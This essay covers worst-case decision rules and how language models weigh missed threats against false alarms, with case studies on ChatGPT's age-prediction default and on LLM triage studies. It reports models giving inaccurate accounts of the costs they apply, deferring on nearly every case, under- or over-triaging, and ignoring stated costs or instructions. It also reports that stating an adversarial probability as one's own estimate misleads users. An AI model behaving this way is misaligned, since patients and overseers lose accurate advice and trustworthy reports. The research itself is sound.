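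Ellsberg's two urns illustrate the reason for the weaker condition. People tend to prefer betting on the known urn whichever color wins. No single belief explains this, because red and black would both need a chance below 50% in the unknown urn. But if a fair coin picks the winning color, a bet on the unknown urn wins with probability 50% whatever the urn contains. Mixing two uncertain bets can therefore cancel the uncertainty about the odds, which mixing one of them with a fixed prize can't do.

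The main argument for maxmin is that these choices seem reasonable, even to many people who know the classical theory. The theorem gives a designer limited guidance, because C is whatever set accounts for a person's choices and may be wider or narrower than the evidence supports. If C contains a single distribution, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

Randomizing also lowers the worst-case expected loss for the alarm. A user who raises it with probability 5/6 has an expected loss of (5/6)(1 − p) + (1/6)(5p), which is 0.83 for every value of p, compared with a worst case of 0.98 for a user who always raises it.

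### Minimax regret

*Regret* is how much more an action loses than the best available action would have lost at the same probability. With L(a, p) for the expected loss of action a, the *minimax regret* rule is

minimize over actions a: max over p of [L(a, p) − min over b of L(b, p)],

where b runs over all the available actions. At 2%, an alarm loses 0.98 when holding would have lost 0.10, a regret of 0.88. At 30%, holding loses 1.50 when an alarm would have lost 0.70, a regret of 0.80. The rule therefore favors holding. The adversary behind maxmin picks the probability at which an action does worst, while the adversary behind minimax regret picks the one at which the user would most wish to have acted differently.

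If there are two actions, the range contains the threshold, and the user may not randomize, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as comparing the midpoint of the range with the threshold. This is because the alarm has the smaller maximum regret exactly when the midpoint is above the threshold.

Adding an option that the rule then rejects can change its choice between the other two. Suppose the user can also order a lockdown, which loses 1.2 units on a harmless case but saves one unit more than an ordinary alarm on a real threat. At 30% the lockdown loses only 0.54, so the greatest regret from holding rises to 0.96, while the alarm's stays at 0.88 and the lockdown's is 1.06. The user now raises the ordinary alarm instead of holding, though the probabilities and the losses from both actions have not changed. Maxmin avoids this problem because it values each action separately.

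### Why a maxmin alarm is not a belief

The maxmin comparison of 0.98 with 1.50 uses a different probability for each action. Raising the alarm does worst when the threat is unlikely, so the rule calculates its value at a 2% chance of a threat and the value of holding at 30%. Nobody can believe both probabilities at once, so a user who raises the alarm because of this comparison is not claiming that the threat is likely.

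A little algebra makes the point sharper. For a range from a to b and a cost ratio R, maxmin favors the alarm when a + Rb ≥ 1. An ordinary user who minimizes expected loss would make the same choice with a probability of

(a + Rb) / (1 + R).

In the example this is 25.3%, compared with 23% at a cost ratio of 3 and 16% at a cost ratio of 1. A real probability estimate would not depend on how much harm a miss does, so anyone who inferred a belief from the maxmin user's alarms would be measuring the costs as well as the evidence.

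A system misleads users when it reports the adversary's probability as its own estimate. Suppose it reports a risk of 30% because it used that figure to evaluate holding. A user with a cost ratio of 3 has a threshold of 25% and would raise the alarm. If given the actual range, the same user would hold under maxmin, because the worst loss is 0.90 from holding and 0.98 from an alarm. The report therefore misleads even a user who applies the same worst-case rule as the system. A better report would give the range, the recommended action and the rule that led to it.

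### Robust training and the worst tail

*Distributionally robust training* applies the maxmin idea to the training loss. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training data. Robust training instead solves

minimize over θ: max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(θ)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and U is a set of populations the model might face, such as different hospitals or small distortions of the training data. The designer imagines an adversary who moves the model to whichever population it handles worst.

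Minimizing worst-case loss can make a model report the probability that holds in the worst-case population. Suppose cases with identical evidence turn out to be real 2% of the time at one site and 30% at another, and the model can't tell the sites apart. If it states 16%, the midpoint, its expected log loss at the second site is 0.67. Stating 30% cuts that to 0.61, and no other answer has a lower worst case. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but minimizing its worst case here favors the correct probability for the second site, even when the case comes from the first.

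Robust training can lower a model's estimate of a threat as well as raise it. Outcomes are hardest to predict when their probability is near 50%, so a robustly trained model states the value in the range closest to 50%. For rare threats, that is the top of the range. For a range of 70% to 98%, it is 70%, which is below the midpoint and may cause too little alarm.

The new site from the first section, where the base rate lies between 0.5% and 5%, is a case of the first kind. A robust model assigns flagged cases there a risk of 21%, the highest consistent with the evidence. If the designer lets the adversary choose any base rate, the worst one for the warning system is about 51%. The model then assigns flagged cases a risk of 84%, almost the same as the model trained on balanced data. Robust training does not distort the estimates this way when a flexible model can identify each site, because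 the model can then assign each site its correct risk.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) looks at bad outcomes instead of bad populations. It is the average loss in the worst share α of outcomes, and for a random loss L it equals

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α }.

The number t is the threshold where the bad tail begins. Some authors use α for the fraction of the distribution outside that tail, so "CVaR at 95%" often means the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

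Minimizing CVaR can lead to an alarm even when the probability is known exactly. The flagged cases are real 9.3% of the time, and at a cost ratio of 5, holding has the lower expected loss. CVaR, however, averages the loss over only the worst outcomes, here the worst fifth for a single case. After an alarm, these are all false alarms, so the average loss is 1. After holding, misses make up 9.3 of the worst 20 percentage points, so the average loss is 5 × 9.3/20, or about 2.3. Minimizing CVaR therefore leads to an alarm, and would do so at any probability above 4%, which is the threshold for minimizing expected loss at a cost ratio of 24.

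CVaR at one fifth also involves an adversary. It equals the highest expected loss that the adversary could cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to five. The adversary raises the chance of a threat from 9.3% to 46% when the choice is to hold, and lowers it to zero when the choice is to sound the alarm. A model trained to minimize the average log loss on the worst fifth of the flagged cases would output a risk of 46%.

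The answer also depends on whether the designer applies CVaR to each case, to guard against a bad individual outcome, or to the whole batch, to guard against a bad total. If the 1,080 flagged cases are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out across them. The worst fifth of possible totals then averages about 567 units for holding and 993 for raising the alarm, so a manager who applies CVaR to the whole batch should hold.

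### Fixing the detection rate

Designers who don't want to price a missed threat sometimes fix the share of threats the system must catch. This is *Neyman-Pearson classification*, which Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, describe as minimizing one kind of error subject to a limit on the other. For a required detection rate d, the problem is

minimize P(alarm | harmless) subject to P(alarm | real threat) ≥ d.

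Neither quantity depends on the base rate, which makes the method attractive when the base rate is unknown.

In the warning system, the sign flags half of the threats. To catch 60%, the system can raise the alarm on every flagged case and on a randomly chosen fifth of the others. It then catches 120 of the 200 threats and raises 2,744 false alarms. With only one sign to go on, the system has no better way to choose among the unflagged cases. Singh and Khim prove that, for any score that depends only on the counts of right and wrong decisions and never falls when an error is corrected, some rule of this form does at least as well as every other classifier. Such a rule raises the alarm when the true probability of a threat is above some threshold, holds below it, and randomizes only at the threshold.

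A detection target therefore implies how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The extra alarms fall on cases with a 1.1% risk, so raising them makes sense only if a miss is at least 88 times as bad. A designer who fixes the target lets the base rate set this ratio. The same 60% target implies a ratio of about 1,800 where one case in 1,000 is real, and 7.2 where one in five is real.

A target for catching threats works only if the designer also counts false alarms. Otherwise the system can meet the target by raising the alarm on every case, like the staff whose manager penalizes only misses. In the warning system, a target of 100% forces an alarm on every case even when false alarms count, because some real threats lack the sign and the system can catch those only by raising the alarm when the sign is absent.

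### When pessimism is justified

Worst-case rules make most sense when there is a real adversary. Attackers look for the conditions in which a fraud detector fails, and if they can learn its decision rule and adapt to it, the worst case may be the one the defender should expect. A flood forecaster has no such adversary, since the base rate of floods doesn't depend on the forecaster's decision rule.

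A more common argument for guarding against the worst case is that some harm is irreversible. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a fairly weak form of the *precautionary principle*. Like the ordinary threshold, it rules out waiting for proof, and the words "cost-effective" leave room for weighing both errors.

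Irreversibility is also a reason to raise the cost ratio, and a user can do that without adopting a worst-case rule. In the worked example, a user who takes the midpoint as the probability would not raise the alarm if a miss were 5 times as bad as a false alarm, but would if it were 5.25 times as bad. Someone who thinks the harm from a miss is permanent can include that in the ratio, where others can see it and argue about it.

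Maxmin's most serious practical weakness is that it depends on the ends of the range. With a lower end of 2% and a cost ratio of 5, the decision switches from holding to raising the alarm when the upper end passes 19.6%. An analyst who widens the range from 2–19% to 2–20% to be safe changes the recommendation, and few analysts could defend one upper end against the other. Very wide ranges are worse. If the base rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, Bayes' rule leaves the range at 0 to 100% after the sign appears, however informative the sign is. A maxmin user would then never learn from the evidence, and would raise the alarm on every case if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

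The other difficulty is that raising the alarm may also have a worst case. If evacuating a hospital could cause a loss of anywhere from 1 to 10 units, the worst loss from a false alarm is 9.8, and maxmin favors holding. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle. He argues that every option carries risks, so a principle that forbids risk forbids every option, including doing nothing. People get around this by leaving out some of the harms. The result of maxmin likewise depends on which harms the designer thought to include.

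### ChatGPT's default for uncertain ages

OpenAI applies a precautionary rule to a very large number of people. Since January 2026, it has used a model to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include the account's age, the times of day its user is active and the age the user gave. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get a teen mode with less violent and sexual content and fewer depictions of self-harm. A miss leaves a minor in the adult version, and a false alarm puts an adult in teen mode.

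OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) said that where the company is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it will default to "the safer route" and assume the user is under 18. Its chief executive, Altman (2025), explained this choice in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, writing that OpenAI puts minors' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom because the technology is new and powerful and minors need significant protection. He acknowledged that asking for ID in some cases compromises adults' privacy but called the trade-off worthwhile.

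The default applies when a user's age is uncertain, and following it doesn't require believing that the user is probably a minor. If the chance that an account belongs to a minor is between 2% and 30%, and treating a minor as an adult is five times as bad as treating an adult as a minor, maxmin puts the account in teen mode, while minimax regret leaves it in the adult version.

The best defense of the default is that an adult mistaken for a minor can usually reverse the error, while some harm to a minor may be permanent. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, when a new prediction moves a user into teen mode, the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults can do this by sending a live selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside firm that deletes the images within seven days and doesn't pass them to OpenAI.

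TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adult subscribers who were put in teen mode, and quotes one who would rather cancel than upload a selfie to prove their age. Many of the adults also resented being taken for children, so they read a cautious action as a judgment about them. These are anecdotes, and they don't show how often the model misjudges adults. Under Altman's plan, teen mode would not discuss suicide even for a piece of fiction, and OpenAI might contact parents or the authorities about a minor with suicidal thoughts. An adult mistaken for a minor could therefore lose help with a novel, or possibly face an unwanted intervention.

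There is better evidence of the opposite error, in which the system takes minors for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times made this error for about 12% of minors, which would be 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. The figure is second-hand and may be out of date, but later tests also found this error. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posed as young teenagers on accounts registered to adults. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that they sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, on subjects like puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to teen mode.

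The test accounts show that a company can announce a worst-case default and still flag too few users. A few accounts can't establish how often the system misses real teenagers, though, and the system may need more than a week of activity. The default applies only to accounts that OpenAI counts as doubtful. A lack of history isn't enough to create doubt, since the testers' new accounts did not start in teen mode. The definition of doubt therefore affects the balance of errors as much as the default does.

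Common Sense Media puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over a billion. If about 100 million of them are minors, an account the model has no information about has at most about a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. Taken literally, the policy would put all such accounts in teen mode, which minimizes expected loss only if leaving a minor in the adult version is at least nine times as bad as restricting an adult. Many of the adults would reject that ratio, though many parents would accept it.

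## The cost ratio a language model applies when none is stated

People who ask a chatbot whether a symptom needs emergency care rarely mention how much worse a missed emergency would be than a wasted trip to hospital. The advice still depends on how the two errors are weighted, as does OpenAI's default for doubtful ages. A model's *implied cost ratio* is the cost ratio that best explains its decisions, given the probabilities it states. Estimating this ratio can help show whether a model that raises too many or too few alarms has the wrong probabilities or weighs the errors in a way its users would reject.

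### Recovering the ratio from a model's answers

For each of many cases, researchers ask the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. They then look for the probability threshold that best separates the cases where the model raises the alarm from those where it doesn't. If the model mostly raises the alarm above 16.7% and mostly doesn't below it, its implied cost ratio is 5.

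Decisions are seldom that tidy. A model might hold on a case it puts at 20% and raise the alarm on one it puts at 12%. Economists handle such inconsistencies with a *logit choice model*, in which a lower expected loss makes an action more likely but not certain:

P(alarm) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/β)), where D = p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP.

Here p is the stated probability, and D is the expected loss from holding minus the expected loss from an alarm. D is zero at the threshold, where the model raises the alarm half the time. The number β measures how noisy the decisions are. The larger it is, the more gradually the model switches from holding to raising the alarm as p rises past the threshold.

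Because D equals p × (c_FN + c_FP) − c_FP, D/β is a straight line in p. Fitting the model means finding the slope and intercept that make the observed decisions most likely. With a slope of 12 and an intercept of −2, the line crosses zero at 2/12, or 16.7%, which again gives a cost ratio of 5. A model with these values would raise the alarm on about 29% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 9.3%, and on 83% of those to which it assigns 30%.

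The method recovers only the ratio of the costs. Doubling both costs along with β leaves every choice as likely as before, so we can't tell from the decisions whether a model treats both errors as disastrous or both as trivial. If a model raises the alarm on every case, the method can't recover even the ratio, since any threshold below the lowest probability the model outputs would fit its decisions.

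The method also assumes that the model bases its decision on the probability it states. Suppose a model acts on accurate probabilities with a cost ratio of 10, so it raises the alarm at odds of 1:10 or higher. If its stated odds are five times too high, its alarms will appear to start at odds of 1:2, or 33%, and the recovered cost ratio will be 2. Overstating risk therefore makes the model appear to give misses less weight than it does, and understating risk has the opposite effect. The method further assumes that one ratio covers every case. A model that treats a missed heart attack as worse than a missed fracture may apply a different ratio to each, and the fitted ratio is then a compromise between them.

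### How models describe their own costs

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one with minimal reasoning and one with a lot. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so the researchers also estimated a cost for deferring.

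In several settings the models almost always deferred, which put the implied cost of deferring close to zero. The wording of the prompt may have encouraged this, because models were asked whether they could make a decision and faced no penalty for answering "no". Whatever the reason, a model that almost always defers rarely risks a miss or a false alarm, so its answers are weak evidence of how it weighs one against the other.

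The models became more decisive when the prompt included a probability, even if the number was the model's own estimate from an earlier conversation. This raised the implied cost of deferring. The implied cost ratio therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a developer can't assume it will stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use, both for the task in general and for particular cases. The models tended to exaggerate how much worse they treated a miss than a false alarm. To compare the stated costs with the recovered ones, the researchers combined each set with the model's stated probabilities and counted how often the resulting best action matched the model's actual decision.

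| Model | Matches using self-described costs, general | Matches using self-described costs, case by case | Matches using recovered costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The recovered costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions, but the gaps for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are too large for that to explain. Llama showed almost no gap. Its case-by-case descriptions matched its heart disease decisions better than the recovered costs did (68% versus 49.5%), which suggests that no single set of costs explained those decisions well.

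The gap was widest on diabetes, where the costs described by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched none of its decisions and the recovered costs matched 98.6%. A high match rate can be less impressive than it looks, because a model that gives nearly every case the same answer is easy to fit. When the prompt supplied the true probability, the recovered costs matched 90% to 99% of decisions, depending on the model.

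Yamin and colleagues checked how far errors in the stated probabilities could have distorted the ratios. Random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers to the same question changed it by less than 2%. These checks test for random error and wouldn't reveal a consistent bias, such as a model always overstating the risk.

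### The ChatGPT Health emergencies

The best-known example of too little alarm is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested the tool on *triage*, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The test used 60 scenarios written by clinicians across 21 areas of medicine, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, sex and barriers to getting care. The tool *under-triaged* many emergencies, meaning that its advice was not urgent enough. For example, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and for breathing that was about to fail.

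Yamin and colleagues reanalyzed the test as a choice of whether to send a patient to the emergency department. One of their cases describes a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once, without pain, and now feels fine. Like the original researchers, they excluded borderline cases from the main analysis, which left 64 emergencies and 512 other cases.

ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the emergencies and raised false alarms on about 10% of the other cases. The other models caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. All the models ranked the cases well, so the researchers attributed much of the difference to implied costs.

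An experiment with GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the tool, gives this account some support. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

But a lower threshold would normally bring more false alarms too, unless no harmless cases lie between the old threshold and the new one. The other possibility is that the original decisions did not follow the model's own ranking of the cases, which would mean that the threshold was not the only fault. Yamin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health, similarly, may not have applied any one cost ratio consistently, because its threshold alone could not explain all the emergencies it missed.

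OpenAI has not disclosed the tool's system prompt or safeguards, either of which could have changed its advice, so the comparison is not exact. It is still reasonable, because the tool's published decisions agreed more closely with GPT-5-mini's than with those of the other models.

The small number of emergencies is another weakness. The 64 emergencies are 16 versions each of only four medical situations, so a tool that consistently failed on two of them would catch 50%. A second analysis counted borderline cases as emergencies and added textbook examples, giving 640 emergencies among 1,248 cases. The AUCs were lower but still high, at 0.88 to 0.94. Telling GPT-5-mini that misses were 5 or 10 times as bad raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 30%, with only slightly more unnecessary referrals.

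Whether the other models' defaults are better depends on how common emergencies are. In the main analysis, a model that caught every emergency with a 28% false-alarm rate would catch 33 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and send 92 more patients to hospital unnecessarily. That is just under three unnecessary trips for each extra emergency caught, which most people would probably accept. But 11% of the test cases were emergencies. If only 1% of real users had one, there would be about 34 unnecessary trips for each extra emergency caught.

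The format of the answer can also change how well a model seems to perform. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial replication that used other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region. The researchers presented an asthma emergency many times, sometimes making the model pick a letter from A to D and sometimes letting it answer freely. A follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right in 0% to 24% of the forced choices and in all of the free answers, while two Claude models did no worse when forced to choose. Forced choices don't always cause failures. Yamin and colleagues made models choose between yes and no, and most caught nearly every emergency.

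ChatGPT Health also overestimated urgency. According to Pulse Today, it correctly identified only 35% of non-urgent cases, which may have led people to seek medical advice they didn't need. The yes-or-no reanalysis can't show this error, because sending someone with a trivial complaint to an ordinary doctor still counts as a correct "no". An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the test did not reflect how people typically use the tool, which the company continually updates.

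### Steering a model with stated costs

To measure the default ratios, Yamin and colleagues tested six models, each at three reasoning settings, on all 1,248 cases. With no costs in the prompt, the implied ratios ranged from a moderate to a strong weighting against missed emergencies, and they varied with both the model and the reasoning setting. A hospital that switched models, or turned reasoning off to save money, could therefore change its balance of errors without knowing it.

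GPT-5-mini was one of the six models, so the model behind ChatGPT Health seems to have favored false alarms over missed emergencies by this measure, yet the tool missed half of the emergencies. Both findings can be true, because the tool's instructions may have changed the weighting, or the model's probabilities may have been too low. A model with a cost ratio of 5 will not escalate a real emergency if it puts the probability at 15%. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated.

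The researchers then stated seven cost ratios in turn, ranging from a miss being 1/100 as bad as a false alarm to 100 times as bad. For each one, they inferred from the new decisions the ratio that had been applied.

| Model | Response to the stated ratios |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed them closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash | Followed them closely across most of the range with reasoning, but barely moved without it |
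| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction at every reasoning setting, but by less than the prompt asked, especially at the extremes |

The models whose implied cost ratio barely changed kept it high. They still favored the hospital when the prompt made an unnecessary trip the worse error, so the user could not turn off their bias toward alarm. Stating the threshold, such as 9% for a cost ratio of 10, worked about as well as stating the costs.

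Steering was less reliable in the diagnostic tasks. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' implied ratios usually moved toward the stated ones, but GPT-5's moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's did so most often, and Llama's were the most likely to overshoot. The triage study used newer models and only two actions, and its prompt told the model to minimize expected cost. Any of these differences could explain why steering worked better there.

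When stated costs did change decisions in the diagnostic tasks, they seem to have worked mainly by changing the implied costs. To predict how much each prompt would reduce losses, the researchers assumed that the model kept its stated probabilities and adopted the new costs exactly. These predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual reductions. Using the costs the model really adopted raised the correlation to 0.91.

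Supplying the true probabilities had a less predictable effect. Predictions that changed only the probabilities had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reductions. Allowing the implied costs to change too raised the correlation to 0.75. Giving a model better probabilities may therefore also change how it weighs the errors.

A hospital can avoid depending on the model's response to instructions by applying a decision threshold outside the model. Yamin and colleagues suggest that its clinicians choose a cost ratio and review a modest sample of local cases. The hospital can then use the threshold on the model's stated probabilities that gives the lowest total cost in that sample. The threshold does not correct the probabilities, but it compensates for ones that are consistently too high or too low, provided that the model ranks cases well and the relationship between stated and actual risk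 stays the same.

### Errors in both directions

In other triage tests, models have *over-triaged*, meaning that their advice was too urgent. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 566 short notes like those a nurse writes during a call to a medical advice line. Choosing from a list of recommendations, the model picked the right one 47% of the time, a more urgent one 44% of the time and a less urgent one 10% of the time. The paper also re-ran two earlier prompting methods with GPT-5.2 on 50 of the notes. One over-triaged 20% of them and under-triaged 10%, and the other over-triaged 24% and under-triaged 18%.

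Much of the over-triage disappeared when the prompt included the nurses' guideline for the patient's complaint. GPT-5.2 then over-triaged 4% of the notes and under-triaged 5%. Without the guideline, the model may have over-triaged because it didn't know this service's thresholds for urgency, not because it implicitly applied a high cost ratio. The test favors any method that uses the guideline, because the scenarios' writers designed each one around a question in it. "Too urgent" here also means more urgent than the guideline recommends, and those recommendations already reflect a judgment about how to weigh the two errors.

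Two models can also err in opposite directions on the same cases. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested models on 200 synthetic cases of feverish illness based on records from Nigerian clinics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred all 100 emergencies to hospital immediately, but also 85% of the cases that needed only a same-day referral. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, recommended only a same-day referral for 77 of the 100 emergencies.

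Gabriel and Olawuyi conclude that the best model depends on the costs a health system assigns to each error. That is true in principle, but their rankings may be unreliable. Under "balanced" costs, they rank Llama 3.3 70B first, with an average cost of 1.86 per patient against 1.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recalculating the averages from their published costs and error counts gives at least 0.91 for Llama and at most 0.90 for Claude, which reverses the order.

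A single cost ratio can't describe every pattern of errors. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated urgency from conversations between nurses and patients on a scale from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The ratings clustered at 2 and 3 whatever the true level, so the models tended to underrate the most urgent cases and overrate the least urgent. Three expert clinicians who read 50 of the conversations matched the correct ratings far more closely than the models did.

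Clustering near the middle may be a sign of weak discrimination. If all five levels are equally likely and a model has no useful evidence, rating every case 3 gives an average error of 1.2 levels, while rating every case 1 gives an average error of 2. So a model that can't tell the cases apart should stay near the middle if large errors are worse than small ones, even if it treats overrating and underrating alike. Errors at the ends of a scale can also go only one way, since nobody can over-triage a case at the most urgent level. This may explain part of ChatGPT Health's pattern of underrating emergencies and overrating trivial complaints.

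Details that should make no difference can push a model toward a more urgent or a less urgent rating. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the records of 352 children in emergency care, adding one detail at a time, such as the family's insurance or need for an interpreter. The prompt included an instruction to ignore such details. GPT-OSS-120B still changed its urgency rating in 41% of comparisons, raising and lowering it about equally often. MedGemma-27B-IT changed its rating just as often, but lowered it in 32% of comparisons and raised it in 9%.

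The direction of the change also depended on the detail. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, raised the urgency for 17% of children when the family needed an interpreter and lowered it for 9%. When the family had stable housing, it lowered the urgency for 18% and raised it for fewer than 1%. A model with a fixed risk estimate and a fixed cost ratio would not respond to these details. The audit did not collect probabilities, so it can't show whether the details changed the model's estimate of the risk or its weighting of the errors.

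Ratings of suicide risk provide some of the strongest evidence that models can underestimate danger, though this evidence comes from older models. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared Mixtral-8x7B with four trained psychologists on 100 transcripts from a German crisis line for young people. The model identified 6% of the cases that the psychologists' ratings put at very high risk when the prompt contained no examples, and 31% when it did. With examples, it also wrongly rated 8% of the other cases as very high risk.

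The model answered yes or no to 16 questions about risk factors, and a fixed formula turned the answers into a risk level. Without examples, it recognized only 4% of the suicide plans that the psychologists had identified. These misses look more like a failure to recognize the evidence than a result of weighting false alarms heavily, although the model also needs some threshold for answering yes to an ambiguous passage.

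*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) reports closer agreement, but with people's ratings of their own past risk instead of experts' ratings. GPT-4 matched people's own ratings in 80% of suicide and self-harm cases and 88% of partner violence cases, and Claude 3 Sonnet in 78% and 86%. The paper does not report whether the models' other ratings were too high or too low. It cites an earlier study by Elyoseph and Levkovich in which ChatGPT tended to rate suicide risk as less severe than health professionals did.

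Some newer models make fewer errors in both directions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. They over-triaged 5.3%, 6.7% and 7.3% of the time, and under-triaged 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.3%. The under-triage rates rose to between 8% and 22% in high-risk scenarios, where such errors are most dangerous.

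Whether a language model leans toward alarm or away from it varies with the model, the prompt, the answer format and the standard that researchers use to define an error, so this evidence does not support a general claim in either direction. Except in the two studies by Yamin and colleagues, the tests recorded decisions or ratings without asking for probabilities. If a model recommends hospital for too many people in such a test, it may be overestimating their risk, giving great weight to misses or using a different guideline.

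## When stakes or training change the belief itself

A user who tells a model that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm is asking for a lower threshold for raising an alarm. The relative harm of the two errors is not evidence about whether the threat is real, so the model's probability should stay the same. If the model raises the probability too, it counts the harm of a miss twice, once in the probability and once in the threshold.

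### Why the probability should stay fixed

Bayes' rule has no term for losses, so a case that the warning system flags has a 9.3% chance of being real whether the loss from a miss is 2 units or 200.

Someone whose probabilities vary with the stakes can also be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose an operator thinks a flagged case has a 9.3% chance of being real when one dollar depends on it and a 30% chance when 100 dollars do. She will sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the case is real for 10 cents, because she thinks it is worth 9.3 cents. A trader buys 100 of these tickets from her one at a time, paying 10 dollars in total. He then charges her 29 dollars for a single ticket that pays 100 dollars if the case is real, which she values at 30 dollars. The payouts cancel whether or not the case is real, so she loses 19 dollars. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage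 made it an axiom of rational choice that the size of the prize should not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on.

Payoffs are sometimes evidence, though. An insurer that charges 100 dollars for 1,100 dollars of cover probably thinks the chance of a claim is below 9.1%, and a buyer may reasonably take that into account. The requirement applies when the payoffs carry no such information.

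### Probabilities before and after the payoffs

In their work on training small models to decide coherently, Yamin and colleagues tested whether models meet this requirement. They wrote up 200 cases in prose, ten from each of 20 public datasets in areas such as finance, medicine and education. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine university courses, and the event in question is dropping out.

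The researchers first asked each model for the probability of the event, with no mention of actions or payoffs, and averaged five answers per case. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence with a decision attached, and it stated a probability again and chose an action. Five pairs of costs set the correct decision threshold at values from 9.1% to 90.9%. The researchers presented each pair in eight framings, including an insurance premium, a bookmaker's bet, a choice between a flat fee and a contingent one, and a bare statement of how much worse one error is than the other. The six models came from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and had 2 billion to 12 billion parameters. Organizations that must keep data on their own machines often use models of this size.

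*Belief distortion* is the average distance between the two probabilities,

average of |p′ − p_E|,

where p_E is the average from the first conversations and p′ is the probability stated alongside the decision. Some distance would appear even if the payoffs had no effect, because these models sample their words at random and give slightly different answers each time. Yamin and colleagues therefore calculated a noise floor. If σ_C is the spread of repeated answers to the decision question and σ_A the spread of repeated answers to the plain one, the floor is

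√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

The 5 is there because p_E averages five answers. The excess distortion is the square root of the difference between the squared distortion and the squared floor, or zero if the floor is larger. For example, if both spreads are 10 percentage points, the floor is 8.7 points, and a measured distortion of 20 points leaves an excess of 18.

When the models had to answer without reasoning first, the excess was between 16 and 24 points. A 16-point increase would take the warning system's flagged cases from 9.3% to 25%, past the threshold of a user with a cost ratio of 5. Letting the models reason first did not reliably reduce the excess, which ranged from 10 to 27 points across the two prompts that allowed it.

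The models also often failed to act on the probabilities they had just stated. Without reasoning, each model contradicted its own stated probability in a quarter to half of its decisions, compared with half for a model choosing at random. Larger models were barely better. Reasoning made much more difference here, cutting contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, which suggests that much of this second failure comes from skipping the arithmetic.

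None of this shows that stakes push models toward alarm. The distortion measure is absolute, so raising every probability by 20 points gives the same value as lowering every probability by 20, and Yamin and colleagues don't report the direction of the changes. For some of their events, such as a news article becoming popular, a higher probability would not mean more alarm. Models might also have used the prices in the insurance and betting framings as evidence. Cheap cover against a large loss suggests that the loss is unlikely, so a model that used the price this way would lower its probability in the cases where a miss is most expensive.

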